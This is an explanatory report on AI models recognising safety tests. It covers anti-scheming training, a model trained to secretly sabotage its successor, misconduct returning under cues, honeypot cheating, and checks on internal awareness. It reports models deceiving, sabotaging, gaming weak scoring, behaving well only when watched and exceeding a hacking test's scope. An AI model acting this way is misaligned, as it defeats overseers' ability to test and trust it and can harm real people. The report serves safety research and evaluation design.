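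Results on conversations representative of ChatGPT's real use also suggest caution, since the training reduced deception there only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI considers awareness of testing a possible reason for the smaller reduction, but this test also used a different method and mostly involved simpler deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

### A planted goal and later training

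The researchers also tested the method on a model with a hidden goal. They first trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage GPT-5, its supposed successor, though it had no real access to GPT-5. This training also made o4-mini more deceptive on unrelated tasks. They then gave it the usual training against covert actions.

The model became much less likely to attempt sabotage. When it did, it was usually open about it, and sometimes even emailed people to tell them. So the training weakened the goal without fully removing it, and made the model less secretive about pursuing it. When the researchers searched further, they still found cases in which the model pursued the goal secretly.

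The researchers had not taught the model to resist correction, so this experiment provides little evidence about a system that tries to protect its goals from training. Apollo Research considers the method insufficient for future models.

Later training could also undo some of the improvement. After the researchers trained o4-mini further on coding, with more than 100 times the computation they had used to reduce covert actions, its covert-action rate rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still a small fraction of the original 8.7%. References to the specification in its reasoning fell from 81.5% to 65.8%.

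The same kind of training may make tests harder to trust. During a separate OpenAI training run meant only to improve abilities, the model's explicit mentions of being tested rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. Developers could therefore end up with a model that recognises honeypots even if they never train it on them.

### Misconduct that returns with a cue

A model can also pass standard tests and misbehave elsewhere without recognising that it is being tested. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied models trained on narrow examples of bad behaviour, such as code with security flaws. This training can produce much broader misconduct, from dangerous medical advice to praise for Nazis. Developers have tried to prevent this by mixing in harmless examples or training on them afterwards.

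Both remedies worked on the standard questions, such as how to make money quickly. The researchers then added cues that resembled the bad training examples. For the model trained on poisonous fish recipes, they asked about making money in the maritime industry. For the models trained on insecure code, they asked for the answer in the format of a piece of Python code. The results for GPT-4o were:

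| Training | Misaligned answers to standard questions | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversations | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 helpful conversations | near zero | 0.41% |

The researchers also studied inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model then behaved well when they gave it no instruction. But it gave misaligned answers when they told it to be "maximally truth-seeking", an instruction that had no such effect on an ordinary GPT-4.1.

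Models gave fewer misaligned answers when they were trained on answers they had written themselves. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 trained this way gave no misaligned answers under harmless variations of the training instruction. Under the original instruction, it still gave them 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers.

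None of these remedies is adversarial training, which would have required the developers to search for the cues and correct the model's behaviour when they were present. The experiments show how easily a model can learn to behave well only in the contexts its developers test. They also suggest where to search for cues, because an adversary can construct new tests from the topics and formatting of bad training examples if the developers know which examples were bad.

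Dubiński and colleagues still think the remedies can be useful, because they often reduce misconduct even when a cue is present. The 0.41% in the table, for example, is much lower than the 22.3% from mixing, although a widely used model would still produce many bad answers at 0.41%.

### How often current models recognise tests

Anthropic now measures evaluation awareness from its models' internal activity as well as their words. In its audits, one AI model puts the target model through simulated situations, an investigator then examines the target's internal states, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of being tested seems to have influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus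 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

These figures don't show whether awareness made the model behave better, worse or just differently. A model that points out a flaw in a test could receive the same score as one that avoids misconduct because of the test. cheema therefore wants Anthropic to publish the direction and size of the effect.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect in one honeypot by adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line reduced the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%. It hardly affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it.

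Fable 5.2 also cheated in about 10% of runs across a wider set of honeypots, versus about 30% for Opus 5.5. Yet on other tasks it seemed to lie and exploit weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5. This pattern better fits a model that has become better at telling honeypots from other tasks than one that has become less inclined to misbehave in general. The evidence is tentative, since peralice gathered it in a couple of days and tested the added line in only one environment. The line could also have worked by reminding the model that cheating was unwelcome.

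Awareness of being tested doesn't always change a model's behaviour much. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Knecht and colleagues in which a reasoning model's statement that it was being tested had little effect on its behaviour. It also cites other researchers who found that a model's skill at spotting tests doesn't predict whether it will act on what it notices, or how well it can control whether it does. A high rate of test recognition is therefore a reason to check a model's behaviour more carefully, but is not itself evidence of hidden misconduct.

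Even experts with extensive access can disagree about why a model's behaviour improved. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a simulated hacking challenge with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model exceeded the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

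### Making tests more realistic

If a system can't tell honeypots from real opportunities for misconduct, it has to treat them alike. Good behaviour in honeypots would then be good evidence about its behaviour in use, whatever its motive. Developers could also make honeypots so common that any apparent opportunity is probably a test.

This protection weakens quickly as recognition improves. Suppose a system meets 99 honeypots for every real opportunity and never mistakes a real opportunity for a honeypot. The chance that an opportunity is real, given that the system sees no sign of a test, depends on how many honeypots it recognises:

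| Honeypots recognised | Unrecognised honeypots per real opportunity | Chance that the opportunity is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99 | 1% |
| 90% | 9.9 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.99 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 0.099 | 91% |

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a standard way to measure how easily models recognise each test and how well each model distinguishes tests from real use. Developers could use it to find the tests that models recognise most easily, then repair or discard them.

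The improvement may not last, however, because, as Hobbhahn points out, more capable models will eventually recognise even realistic tests. Some awareness of being tested may also be unavoidable. According to *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), many of the risks that researchers test for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use. A model that suddenly seems to control such a task has good reason to suspect a test, however convincing the details are.

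Copying real situations helps only partly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the company starts some audits from real internal sessions but uses them sparingly. Using too many could limit the audit to a few situations, and one model's session may look unnatural to another. Flaws in a simulated computer can also reveal that the situation isn't real.

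### Keeping some tests out of training

Developers can keep some honeypots out of training, like the held-out attacks described earlier, and use them to detect a model that has only memorised the features of the training honeypots. Anthropic says the tests in its alignment assessment share no tooling, prompts or detailed scenarios with its training, except where marked. The experiment with o3 and o4-mini used separately built tests for the same purpose.

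Reserved tests can miss misconduct because a model's ability to recognise tests can generalise. A model that has learned to be honest whenever a situation looks artificial will pass artificial tests it has never seen, including those that another team built. Reserved tests are much better at detecting memorisation than at detecting this broader skill.

Tests held out of training can become unreliable if developers repeatedly use them to choose between models. Suppose one training run in ten produces a model that passes these tests only because it recognises them as tests. Developers who try 20 runs have an 88% chance of getting at least one such model. If they release the model with the best results, it may be one of these, even though they never trained on the tests.

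When developers catch rare misconduct, they could create many variations of the situation before correcting the model, then train on some and hold out the rest for testing. This would make better use of a scarce example. But if the same people or programs write every variation, all of them may contain the same clues that the situation is a test.

Outside testers with different methods can help avoid shared blind spots. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators caught several recent incidents that its internal tests missed. Its audits at the time had relatively thin coverage of very long tasks and of several AI agents working together.

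### Checking what the model believes

Researchers could distinguish the three effects more directly by looking inside a model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six open models and found that each distinguished between tests and real use in at least some layers. If researchers can find this distinction, they can try to switch it off during a test.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. When they adjusted its internal activations during a test, it behaved as it did with real users.

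Developers could run the same check after training on honeypots. If misconduct returned when they suppressed the model's awareness of testing, its good behavior had depended on that awareness. If it didn't, they would have better evidence that the inclination to misbehave had weakened. They could also check whether the internal signs that the model suspects a test appear in real use. A model that had become more suspicious in general should show them in both settings, while one that had become better at telling tests from real use should show them mainly in tests.

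The check works only if researchers have found the representation the model uses. Otherwise, they may suppress one sign of awareness and leave another intact. As with latent adversarial training, altering activations can also put a model into a state that no real input would produce, so any resulting misconduct may be an artefact of the alteration. If developers train a model to pass the check, they may teach it to represent this awareness in a form the check misses.

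Reading a model's written reasoning is easier, but it has similar problems. Apollo's researchers found that o3 used strange private terms and sometimes reasoned at great length before acting without reaching a clear conclusion. Its longest transcript was about as long as *Macbeth*. OpenAI wants developers to preserve readable reasoning, because training pressure on it can make it less informative. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 could control the contents of its reasoning more reliably than most earlier models, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

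Outside evaluators often can't examine a model's internals, so they have to rely on its behaviour and whatever reasoning they can see. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions one evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model had referred to being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.
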